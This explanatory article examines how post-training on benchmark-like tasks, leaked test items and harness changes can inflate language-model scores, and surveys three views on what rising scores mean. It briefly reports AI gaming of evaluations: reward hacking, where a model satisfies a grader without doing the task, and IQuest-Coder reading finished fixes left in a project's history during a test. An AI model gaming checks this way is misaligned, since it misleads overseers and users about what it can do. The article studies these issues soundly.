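# Benchmark-targeted post-training and the gap between measured and real-world reasoning gains

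## Post-training, benchmarks and the ways a score can rise

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers of large language models use benchmarks to show how good their models are, and they also train those models on large collections of practice tasks, many of which closely resemble the benchmark tasks. This is called benchmark targeting, or "benchmaxxing" in the field's slang. Developers can do it without cheating, since the training data need not include any test questions. But a model trained on thousands of tasks of one kind may improve more at that kind than at anything else, in which case its scores overstate its general improvement. Researchers disagree about the size of this overstatement, which matters for any estimate of the rate of AI progress based on benchmark scores.

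### How developers make a reasoning model

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The resulting base model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. All later training is called post-training. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers to prompts, often written by another model. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A reasoning model has learned, largely at this stage, to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering.

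Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check to tell success from failure, so it suits tasks whose outcomes a program can confirm. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives mathematical problem-solving and instruction following as examples.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for one such model. The team's company, Prime Intellect, started from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. They trained it on worked examples in two rounds, first chat and reasoning, then tool use. They then used reinforcement learning on a mix that included 21,200 mathematics problems, 29,300 science questions, 11,600 logic puzzles and 8,600 programming challenges. The finished model scored 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, which the team puts at 8% above Z.ai's own model built from the same base. Since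 both models had the same pretraining and the team tested both with its own software, most of that gap presumably comes from post-training.

### One coding task, from attempt to reward

In an invented example, a library for handling dates crashes whenever a user enters 29 February. Somebody reports the bug on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and a maintainer later merges a fix with a new test for leap days. To turn this into a training task, an engineer or, more likely, a program restores the library to its state before the fix, uses the bug report as the prompt and hides the new test.

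The model receives the report and a sealed-off copy of the code, where it can run commands and edit files. Senghaas and colleagues allowed it up to 200 turns. When the model submits its work, the grader, which here is a program that runs the tests, gives a reward of 1 if the leap-day test that failed before now passes and the tests that passed before still pass. Otherwise the reward is 0.

A single attempt teaches little, so a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model try the same task several times and compares the results. In the version that the developer DeepSeek sets out in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), each attempt *i* gets an "advantage":

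Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for that attempt and mean(R) is the average over the group. Say two of eight attempts fix the date bug. The mean is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, and training shifts the model towards whatever it did in the two successes. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

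The formula contains only the reward, so training reinforces any habit that raises it, whether that habit makes for good programming or merely suits this sort of bug report and test.

### Why a benchmark can double as a training environment

Developers package a training task as an RL environment, which consists of the task, the software setting in which the model attempts it, and the grader. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for software repair, has the same parts. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes each item as a bug report, a snapshot of the code, an executable copy of the project, and scripts that run the tests and compute the score. The best-known subset, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 hand-checked Python tasks from only 12 repositories. The date bug above would fit into the benchmark unchanged. A tester adds the result to a score, while a trainer uses it to update the model. Prime Intellect's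 software uses the same functions for both purposes.

A team that can build a training set of this kind can also build a benchmark, and some teams do both. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 code changes linked to bug reports, filtered them to about 153,400 candidates, and ended with 21,336 working tasks, which they offer as training material. They also picked 294 tasks from the same supply for a benchmark. For the filtering, they trained a model to judge whether a bug report is clear and its tests fair, using labels that human annotators had given to SWE-bench tasks. The annotators' standard for a good SWE-bench task therefore shapes the training set, even where the set contains no SWE-bench tasks.

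Collections of training tasks have since grown. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) released 32,079 ready-made tasks in 20 programming languages and more than 120,000 others with less preparation. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks for its V3.2 model and kept an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 environments made from real bug reports, plus thousands of command-line tasks in the Harbor format. The latest version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, is hosted on Harbor's own hub. Benchmark environments can also be used for training. *Medmarks* (2026), which presents a suite of medical benchmarks, reports training a small model for 500 steps on three of the suite's environments to show that they were suitable.

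None of this proves that developers intended to inflate scores. A developer who wanted a model that repairs software would probably build tasks from bug reports and tests even if SWE-bench had never existed, because public code is a large source of tasks with solutions that a program can check.

### The trade in environments

Developers also buy environments. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier labs and "neolabs" (younger developers such as Cursor). The sellers include start-ups that make only environments and older data firms, such as Mercor and Surge, that used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Labs also have their own teams making environments, and one founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing".

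The products range from a code repository with a bug in it to working imitations of Airbnb, Excel or a Bloomberg terminal, where the model must click and type to reach a result that a grader can check. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and office work such as expense reports and customer records is growing fast. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A plain replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned figures around $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

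Buyers care a great deal about task difficulty. As the GRPO formula shows, a model learns nothing from a task it never solves, so several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 to 3% of attempts. Buyers care even more about reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task. Their concern helps limit the crudest kind of score inflation, but it doesn't address narrowness, because a model can solve every training task without reward hacking and still have learned mostly how to solve similar tasks.

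The interviews contain hints about how closely training environments resemble benchmarks, but no measurements. Barber and Denain themselves describe repository tasks as similar to SWE-bench Verified. Prime Intellect pays bounties for new environments, some of them built on prominent benchmarks, and one interviewee thought the best task builders are probably people who create benchmarks that others actually use. However, a founder described a move from simple SWE-bench-style tasks towards realistic programming environments with issue trackers and code editors. A start-up employee estimated that requests for training environments were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking. None of the people quoted describes an order meant to raise a particular score, but this is weak evidence that labs don't place such orders, because buyers would have little reason to say so and sellers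 often do not know what a lab does with its purchase.

One founder, though, said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well to other capabilities. Even within the industry, then, some people think certain training gains transfer better than others.

### Four reasons why a score rises

When a new model beats its predecessor on a benchmark, part of the gain may come from general capability, which carries over to tasks unlike those the model trained on. This carryover is called transfer, and training on benchmark-like tasks can produce it too. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks raised scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points. Four of the six appeared only after the team had collected its training data. Most of the six share a format with the training tasks, so the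 result is weaker evidence of transfer to very different work.

Benchmark targeting raises a score by making the model better specifically at the benchmark's kind of task. The model learns the expected answer format, the usual size of a fix, and what such graders tend to reward. *LegoEnv* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning on 1,516 environments, a model's pass rate on a separate test went from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40 and then levelled off, while its reward on the training environments kept climbing. The test gains were not statistically significant, so the shape of the curves is more informative than the size of the gains. If a benchmark resembled the training environments closely enough, its score would probably keep climbing with the training reward after any wider improvement had stopped.

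Item leakage occurs when a benchmark's own questions, answers or hidden tests enter the training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. This can happen by accident, since popular benchmarks are on the open web (SWE-bench has been since late 2023), and it can happen before post-training begins. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave base models a test question and let them keep writing after answering it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test. Across all runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, along with the reference solutions. The comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9%.

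The remaining cause is the harness, the software around a model in a test, which includes the prompts, tools, memory, and limits on time or tokens. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Z.ai's report shows a larger effect on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. GLM-5 scored 55.3% with its full search history in view and 62.0% when the harness hid all but the results of the five latest rounds. When the harness also wiped the history each time it grew too long, the score reached 75.9%, a rise of more than 20 points with no change to the model. People who use the model in that harness do get the benefit, but a chart that credits the gain to the model is wrong.

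In practice these causes mix. A model can overfit to the harness in which it trained, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes varying the harness during training to prevent this. Teams also tune harnesses on parts of SWE-bench (Badertdinov et al., 2025), so a harness can itself be a product of benchmark targeting. Faulty graders and answers looked up during a test distort scores as well. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder read finished fixes in a project's later history, which a misconfigured test had left in place.

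### Where targeting ends and leakage begins

Qin and colleagues propose a line between the two, with their own word, "benchleaking", for item leakage. In condensed form, their scheme looks like this:

| | Benchmarking | Benchmaxxing | Benchleaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the benchmark | Testers use items kept out of training | Developers optimise towards the benchmark | Test items enter the training data |
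| Test items in training? | No | No, but data of the same kind | Yes: questions, reference answers or hidden tests |
| Typical evidence | Scores hold on fresh or altered versions | High scores do not carry over to fresh or altered versions | The model reproduces exact test items absent from its input |

The middle row is more useful than the bottom row, whose evidence separates the cases less cleanly than the layout suggests. A model that has memorised leaked answers will also do worse on altered versions, so a drop there, such as the 13.3 and 15.8 points Qin and colleagues measured for two models, could come from either targeting or leakage. A model trained on thousands of Python bug fixes may also do well on new ones. This scheme would then count its result as honest benchmarking, although its score could still lead readers to overestimate its abilities on other tasks.

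Paraphrased test questions make the middle row hard to apply. Suppose a test question asks how long a 240-litre tank takes to drain at 8 litres a minute, and a training question asks how long a 240-litre barrel takes to empty at the same rate. Qin and colleagues count the synthesis of similar examples as benchmaxxing, so the barrel question would be permitted rather than treated as leakage. Yet they worry about leakage because a score may reflect recall, and a model that has memorised "30 minutes" for the barrel question can answer the tank question without doing any arithmetic.

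The paper's measurements leave this question open. It counts an item as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer, with no differences except in capitals and spacing. Paraphrases do not count. This strictness is reasonable because an exact match is usually hard to explain without exposure, and the paper warns that a count of zero does not show that the data is clean. However, a developer could escape this check entirely by using a program to paraphrase every test question before training on it.

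*SCALECUA* (2026), on training models to operate computers, uses a different rule for leakage. It generates training tasks from existing ones and counts a task as leakage only if it copies the objective or the judge of a benchmark task. The barrel copies the objective, so it has leaked under the wording of that rule. The paper's audit also found a different borderline case, 2.10% exact reuse of graders from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, which it attributes to generic grading templates.

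A more workable rule is to count a test item as leaked if a model could get it right by memorising the training item and learning nothing else. Under this rule, the earlier barrel problem is leakage, while training on a barrel of 350 litres that drains at 7 litres a minute is targeting, because memorising that answer would not be enough. Coding tasks are still hard to classify, because the fix for one bug can reveal half of the fix for another.

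### Splitting a rise of 20 points

Suppose a new model scores 60 on a public benchmark where its predecessor scored 40. A tester then runs both models in the same harness on new tasks of the same kind and on equally hard tasks of a related kind.

| Test | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Fresh tasks of the same kind | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| Related tasks of another kind | 40 | 50 | 10 |

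The new model's gain is 2 points smaller on fresh tasks of the familiar kind, which it cannot have memorised, so leakage accounts for those 2 points. It gains 18 points on these tasks but only 10 on fresh tasks of an unfamiliar kind, so targeting accounts for another 8. The harness did not change, so it contributes nothing. On these numbers, the remaining 10 points, or half of the rise, reflect general improvement in capability.

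The calculation assumes that the three tests are equally hard, and small differences in difficulty can change the result. If the old model had scored 37 on the fresh tasks, the new model's gain there would be 21 points, more than on the public benchmark, and the apparent leakage would vanish. Chance alone can cause a shift of this size. With 500 tasks in each test, the standard error of the difference between scores of 60 and 58 is about 3 points, so a tester could not distinguish a 2-point leak from no leak. The same gain in points can also reflect different amounts of improvement on different tests. If many of the related tasks were slightly too hard for the old model, a modest improvement would raise the score on them a lot.

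The sum also assumes that the effects are separate and add up, which is not quite true. Suppose 5% of the public benchmark leaked and the new model recalls all of it. The model could have solved 58% of those items anyway, so the leak adds only 5 × 0.42, or about 2 points. The same leak would have given the old model 3 points, because it could solve fewer of the items without recall. Qin and colleagues correct scores by marking every leaked item wrong, which here would remove all 5 points. Their correction is therefore better read as an upper limit on what the detected leakage contributed.

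The choice of related tasks probably matters most. If the developer had also trained on those tasks, some of the 10 "general" points would come from targeting a second benchmark. If the tester had picked distant tasks, such as medical questions for a coding model, much real improvement in programming would be counted as targeting. The 8 points of targeting are still useful to someone whose work resembles the benchmark tasks, because the new model solves 58% of such tasks, including ones it has never seen. Someone with different work should expect a gain closer to 10 points than to 20.

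## Three views of what rising scores show

The 20-point split above uses invented numbers. For real models, researchers have only partial evidence, and they draw three different conclusions from it. The overstatement view is that scores rise faster than capability because developers train towards the tests. The generality view is that most of the gains carry over to a wide range of tasks. The task-by-task view is that the gains are real but confined to the tasks developers trained for, which isn't much of a problem if those tasks are useful work. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and some hold parts of two.

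### The overstatement view

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, so its tasks are mostly ones whose results a program can check.
2. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs the same kind of task, so a developer who has seen a benchmark can build training tasks like it.
3. Customers and investors judge new models by their benchmark scores, so developers have a strong reason to build those training tasks.
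4. Training on a narrow set of tasks mostly improves a model at similar tasks.

It follows that scores go up by more than general capability does, even without item leakage.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, makes the first two points most directly in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025). He calls benchmarks "almost by construction verifiable environments", so models can be trained for them with reinforcement learning and synthetic examples. He describes lab teams building training environments close to the benchmarks until the model has a narrow peak of ability covering each one. The result is a "jagged" model, brilliant at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. He also reports a general loss of trust in benchmarks over the year.

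In the same review, he still credits reinforcement learning with most of 2025's gains in capability and predicts rapid further progress. He also describes its rewards as objective and "non-gameable", which seems to conflict with his distrust of benchmarks. The two views are compatible if the model gets its rewards by actually solving the tasks and the distortion comes from the developer's choice of which tasks to reward.

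On the third point, Nick Heiner of the data company Surge describes a familiar cycle in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026). A lab publishes impressive charts, people try the model and find it worse than they expected, and they accuse the lab of benchmaxxing. Heiner says weak benchmarks stay in use because judging a benchmark's methods takes time and expertise, while anybody can recognise a popular leaderboard. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter says he thinks AI companies treat benchmarks as marketing because they have noticed that good scores raise their valuations and that objections from obscure academics don't lower them. He would rather measure what the models do for actual users.

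### Goodhart's law

The first three steps are an instance of Goodhart's law, which comes from economic policy in the 1970s and is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (tianpan.co, 2026). A measure is useful as long as it moves together with something people care about. Once people are rewarded for the measure itself, they look for the easiest way to raise it, which may do little for the thing they cared about.

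According to Heiner, training towards a benchmark at first also improves the ratings people give the model's answers. Later, he says, the score keeps rising while the ratings stay flat, and with still more training the ratings fall. His account only describes a pattern, and his employer sells the human judgement he recommends as a remedy, so the account needs support from elsewhere. But it raises the useful point that a developer can be right to train towards a benchmark for a while and wrong to continue.

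The AI evaluation blogger shash42 offers a sharper version of the law in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, writing that a benchmark measures the simplest way to improve its score. shash42 suggests imagining a model trained on similar tasks until it scores 90%, then asking what it still could not do. On a software repair benchmark with hidden tests, the model might still be unable to write code that colleagues can read or decide whether a bug is worth fixing, since the tests reward neither. Heiner gives a cruder example from IFEval, a test of instruction following. One prompt asks for a story that limits the use of the letter "I", and the checker counts the letter but doesn't check whether the answer is a story.

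A faulty checker can also make a score too low. In another of Heiner's examples, an agent has to enter a phone number, and the checker accepts only one format, which the prompt does not specify. Two Anthropic models, Haiku and Fable, both score 20%, although Heiner says that Fable gets the task right 80% of the time. If Anthropic trained Fable on tasks with the same checker, Fable's score could rise from 20% to 80% without any new ability. The final score would be accurate, but the rise would mislead anyone who uses scores to estimate the speed of progress.

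Scores can rise without any training towards the test. Benchmark builders often run a current model on their draft questions and keep only those it gets wrong. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the builder publishes the other 300, the model's score at launch is 0%. If its mistakes were purely random, a new model of the same ability would get 70% of the published questions right. In practice, as shash42 acknowledges, the remaining questions are often harder, so the mistakes are not purely random. Part of the rapid early rise on such a benchmark would still come from chance.

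### The law as a game

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, turn Goodhart's law into a mathematical game between an evaluator and a model developer. Each task *f* has a weight μ(f) for how much it matters to society, and the value of a model θ is the weighted average of its scores:

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) · f(θ)

The evaluator knows only some of the tasks and publishes a fixed list of them. The developer sees the list and builds whichever model scores best on it. Truong and colleagues prove that if the list leaves out any tasks, the evaluator cannot guarantee that the developer builds the best model for society, even if no test items leak.

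The theorem shows what can happen but does not give the typical size of the loss. If training for the listed tasks also improved performance on the missing ones, the developer's best choice might also be society's. The result's practical importance therefore depends on transfer, the fourth step of the argument above.

Their remedy is to make the test unpredictable. If the evaluator draws one task at random, the developer does best by training for the average of all the tasks that might come up, weighted by how likely each one seems. Society's loss is then at most

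4B × TV(μ, π)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task, and π is the developer's guess about the draw. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between π and μ. Suppose bug repair and code review matter equally, but the developer expects bug repair with a probability of 60%. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so with scores out of 100 the loss is at most 40 points. If the developer expects bug repair with a probability of 90%, the distance is 0.4 and the bound is 160 points, which is useless because no loss can exceed 100. The guarantee therefore has content only when the developer's guess is already fairly close to what society needs. Repeated testing also gives the developer more information about which tasks the evaluator tends to draw, so even a secret test loses some of its protection over time.

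### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever offers the best-known explanation of why the fourth step might be true. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs Safe Superintelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a long interview with him, *Ilya Sutskever*, on 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). In it, Sutskever says he is puzzled that models do so well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lags far behind. He gives the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

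Sutskever suggests two explanations for the gap between models' scores and their usefulness. The first, which he calls more whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The second is that researchers who want good scores at launch take inspiration from the evaluations when they choose what to train on. They had little to choose in pretraining, which used all the text they could get, but in reinforcement learning they must decide which environments to build. Sutskever thinks they draw on the evaluations inadvertently. Combined with models' poor generalisation, this could explain much of the gap.

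Both parts are necessary. If models generalised as well as people do, practice on benchmark-like tasks would improve their other work too, and it would matter much less where researchers got their ideas for training environments.

Sutskever illustrates this with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel guesses that the second student will have the better career, and Sutskever agrees. He says models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every existing contest problem and generate variations on them.

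The analogy shows well how similar results can reflect very different abilities, but it captures the tradeoffs of drilling less well. A student who spends 10,000 hours on contests can't spend those hours on anything else, whereas a developer with enough money can drill the same model in contests, chemistry and bookkeeping. Sutskever also doesn't clearly explain what the better student has that the model lacks. When Patel asks what that student was doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever answers that some people just have "it".

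His account of the labs is second-hand. He says "From what I hear" when he claims that all the companies have teams producing environments, and the link to evaluations is his own conjecture. He also has a stake in the argument, since his company is betting that new research ideas will matter more than further scaling of current methods. He may still be right, but the interview is better evidence of what an informed insider finds plausible than of what the labs do.

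### Hardt on unequal preparation

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, also worries about preparation, but because it spoils comparisons between models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study developers who add data relevant to a benchmark's kind of task during pretraining. They say that this "is not a malpractice", unlike training on the test data itself. But one family of models may look better than another only because its developer included more such data. This data may also account for "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. The paper is about pretraining, but the reasoning applies equally to post-training.

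In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt asks whether one would prefer a worse student who is better prepared for the exam or a better student who is less prepared. Anyone who prefers the better student has to adjust for preparation, which Hardt does by giving every model the same extra training on the task before the test. After such an adjustment, older and newer models follow the same relation between scale and score, according to a summary by the institute.

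The adjusted comparison shows which model does best after equal preparation. It is more informative than the unadjusted score for estimating progress in the underlying technology. A company that will use a model exactly as released may care more about the unadjusted score, because the extra preparation is part of what it is buying.

Hardt sees value in benchmarks. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and his essay explains why the mistake worked. For nearly a decade, researchers competed on ImageNet, a public test of image recognition. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on other image collections, even though Goodhart's law would suggest that the results became worthless. The models' ranking even held when researchers trained the main models of the period from scratch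 on ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible.

The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are good for ranking models but much worse for measuring how well they perform. Estimating the rate of progress requires the size of each gain as well as the order of the models, so this conclusion is only partly reassuring. The rankings have also become less reliable for language models, whose developers choose their own training data. Slides from Friday Talks (2025), which build on Hardt's work, attribute disagreements between rankings to differences in how much the models were prepared, and report that the rankings agree closely once these differences are removed.

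### The generality view

The argument for general gains is that models tend to improve on many benchmarks together. A model that ranks high on one usually ranks high on others, and Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings). Narrow training should make rankings less consistent, because a model trained mainly on code would move up the coding rankings and stay where it was in the rest. When scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge rise together, a simple explanation is that some shared ability has improved.

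The second premise is that developers have a commercial reason to keep their models useful. They earn money from people who use the models for work, and those people can switch to a competitor. A developer that raised its scores at the expense of usefulness would lose customers. It follows that developers should use benchmarks mostly as a guide to general improvement, and that scores should roughly reflect how much models have improved.

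Even Sutskever accepts part of the generality view. He says more pretraining made models better at everything, more or less uniformly, so his criticism is of the newer stage, reinforcement learning. For the generality view to hold, reinforcement learning must also have broad effects. The coding experiment described earlier, in which scores rose on six outside benchmarks, is some evidence that it can, at least among related tasks.

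It is harder to find someone who defends the whole argument. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability lifts performance everywhere, but presents it as one of two possibilities. A commenter called loveparade makes a point similar to the commercial premise in jxmorris12's thread *Book*, an online discussion of Hardt's book. Loveparade argues that machine learning has progressed despite the abuse of benchmarks because people try new methods and drop the ones they find don't work elsewhere. That argument is about research methods and would need some adjustment before it applied to commercial models.

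The main difficulty is that scores could rise together for another reason, which Epoch AI's essay calls "contingent": developers work on each ability separately. If a lab divided its budget evenly between ten subjects, with no transfer between them, all ten scores would rise every year and its newer models would beat its older ones at everything. The scores would correlate just as they would if a single general ability were improving. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that the span of release dates also matters, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. This may partly explain why Epoch AI finds so much agreement between rankings while the Friday Talks slides emphasise inconsistency.

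The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes the shared factor as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, which is related to capability but may be a distorted reflection of it. If all benchmarks favour short, self-contained tasks with clear answers, a model that improved at such tasks could appear to have improved in general. A consultant whose projects last for months and have no clear answers might see much less of the gain.

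The commercial premise is plausible over a few years but weaker over a few months. Heiner's point about leaderboards suggests that many buyers cannot easily tell which model is best, and Reiter's suggests that a good score can help a developer with investors whatever users think. A model that was bad at everything except benchmarks would probably lose out to competitors. Competition would do less to deter a developer from raising a model's scores by 15 points when its real improvement was worth only 10.

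### The task-by-task view

Someone could accept nearly everything Sutskever says about his hard-working student and still be optimistic. Suppose that student could spend 10,000 hours on programming contests, another 10,000 on debugging and another 10,000 on insurance claims. An insurer would have no reason to mind that practice in contests had done nothing for the claims work. The argument might go as follows:

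1. Reinforcement learning makes models good at the tasks they practise and does less for other tasks.
2. Developers can build practice tasks for a large share of valuable work.
3. A model that does valuable work well is useful, however it learned to do so.

Training models to do well on a benchmark is progress wherever the benchmark resembles useful work, and the way to make models more useful is to build more and better benchmarks.

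Patel puts a version of this to Sutskever, without committing himself to it. If superhuman results in coding contests do not bring good judgement about a codebase, he says, one of two possible responses is to expand the set of environments so that the model also practises making the best application for various purposes. Karpathy suggests a related division of labour. He suspects that the labs will produce something like a generally capable college student, and that application companies will use private data and feedback to turn teams of these into professionals in particular fields.

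Barber and Denain describe a market for environments in which labs are buying more and more office tasks, which fits this view. However, a lab that expected broad transfer would also want varied environments, so the purchases are weak evidence about which view the labs hold.

A rough calculation suggests the approach is affordable for common kinds of work. At $1,000 per task, which is within the price range given earlier, a skill that needed 1,000 tasks would cost $1 million, and 1,000 such skills would cost $1 billion, before any spending on computing. That is less than the yearly sum Anthropic reportedly discussed. The figure of 1,000 tasks per skill is a guess, and the conclusion would change if a skill needed 100,000. It also wouldn't hold for a skill that only one small firm needs, such as working with its unusual accounts, because nobody would spend $1 million to teach it.

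Patel's other response to Sutskever is also the main objection to the task-by-task view. He asks why a model that is superhuman at coding contests should not become a more tasteful programmer in general. Perhaps developers should stop adding training environments and look for a way for models to learn from one and improve at something else. He points out that people don't need a purpose-built curriculum with a reward for each step. A junior researcher picks up a way of thinking by talking to a mentor and seeing the mentor's code. If a model needs separate training for every such skill, it generalises weakly, and this will keep showing in jobs full of unforeseen tasks.

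A defender can reply that this makes progress expensive but still real. That seems right, but tasks that are hard to grade pose a bigger problem for the second premise. Heiner argues that neither mechanical checks nor AI judges can assess good writing, and Surge pays professional writers to compare answers instead. If a grader measures only part of the job, a developer can train on thousands of relevant tasks and still miss what customers value.

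The dispute between the overstatement and task-by-task views is partly about labels. shash42 notes that a benchmark is usually named after a broad ability but tests only a narrow part of it, and suggests choosing more appropriate names. A score of 90% might accurately measure how well a model repairs Python bugs that come with tests, but presenting it as 90% of software engineering would greatly exaggerate the model's ability. People on both sides could agree about what the model can do and still disagree about whether its score is inflated.

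### Four questions that divide the views

The three views differ more clearly in their predictions. Their holders have mostly not written predictions down, so the ones here are inferred from their arguments.

| Question | Overstatement view | Generality view | Task-by-task view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training on benchmark-like tasks transfer? | Only to similar tasks | Yes, even to quite different tasks | Only to similar tasks, so each skill needs its own training |
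| Do untargeted tests rise as fast? | No | Roughly, yes | No, until developers start to train for them |
| Does targeting explain disappointing field results? | To a large extent | No, other obstacles do | Only for work that training did not cover |
| Is targeting's share of the gains growing? | Yes | No | Yes, but over a widening range of useful work |

Transfer is the easiest of these to study by experiment. A researcher can train a model on benchmark-like tasks, then compare it on other kinds of tasks with a copy that didn't get that training. Broad transfer would count against the overstatement and task-by-task views, while narrow transfer would count against the generality view. Defenders of the generality view could still argue that larger models with more varied training generalise better than the small models most researchers can afford to train.

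Tests that developers don't target would help explain why scores rise together. If scores on these tests rise as fast as scores on the famous ones, separate work on each ability becomes a poor explanation. But it is hard to know what developers have trained on. Timing can provide a clue. If either the overstatement view or the task-by-task view is right, scores on a benchmark should rise faster once it becomes popular, while the generality view gives no reason to expect this.

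The overstatement and task-by-task views imply similar test results, so field results are the better way to tell them apart. Suppose a lab trains on thousands of bookkeeping tasks and its model goes from 40% to 70% on a bookkeeping benchmark. Bookkeepers who use the model should notice a large improvement if the task-by-task view is right, and a much smaller one if the overstatement view is right, because the benchmark contains the checkable part of bookkeeping and leaves out much of their daily work. Weak field results alone would not settle the matter, because a defender of the generality view would attribute them to obstacles outside the model. For example, an office that waits a week for each approval won't work much faster even with a perfect model.

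The share of gains that comes from targeting matters most for claims that progress is speeding up. If scores rise by 10 points one year and 16 the next, while targeting's share goes from 20% to 50%, general capability contributes 8 points in both years and targeting accounts for all of the apparent acceleration. If the share had stayed at 20%, general capability's contribution would have risen from 8 points to almost 13.

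There is some reason to expect the share to grow. Karpathy says that reinforcement learning took up computing power originally intended for pretraining. If Sutskever is right that pretraining improved models evenly, labs have been moving resources from more general training to more specific training. But one founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed says the environments have also become more varied and realistic. Practice on a wide enough range of tasks might teach a model habits that work almost anywhere, such as checking its own results. If so, the share could fall even as spending on environments rises.

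## Experiments that train models on a benchmark's kind of task

Most developers keep their training data private, so researchers who want to measure the effect of targeting often do some of the training themselves, mostly on small open models. Their experiments show fairly consistently that training on a benchmark's kind of task can raise scores a lot, even without leaked test items. The results differ much more on how little this training helps elsewhere.

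### Giving every model the same preparation

Hardt's proposal to prepare all models equally before a test comes from an experiment on models that other developers had already released. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* compares 56 base models dating from March 2021 to June 2024. They have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The two main tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

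Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the team first had to separate the effect of compute from the effect of age. They estimated each model's pretraining compute C as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Then they fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and ε is noise. Extra compute has no effect below a threshold c, and above it accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute at the rate α. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. The team chose that date because in late 2023 developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Moving the date by two months in either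 direction did not change the conclusion.

The newer models' advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Taken at face value, these gaps suggest that developers had become much better at turning compute into ability.

The team then trained all 56 models on the same material and tested them again. The material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved a great deal, while the newer ones improved little. The team also tested the trained models on five harder benchmarks, without collecting new training data for those benchmarks.

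| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage before (points) | Size of the gap after (points) | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
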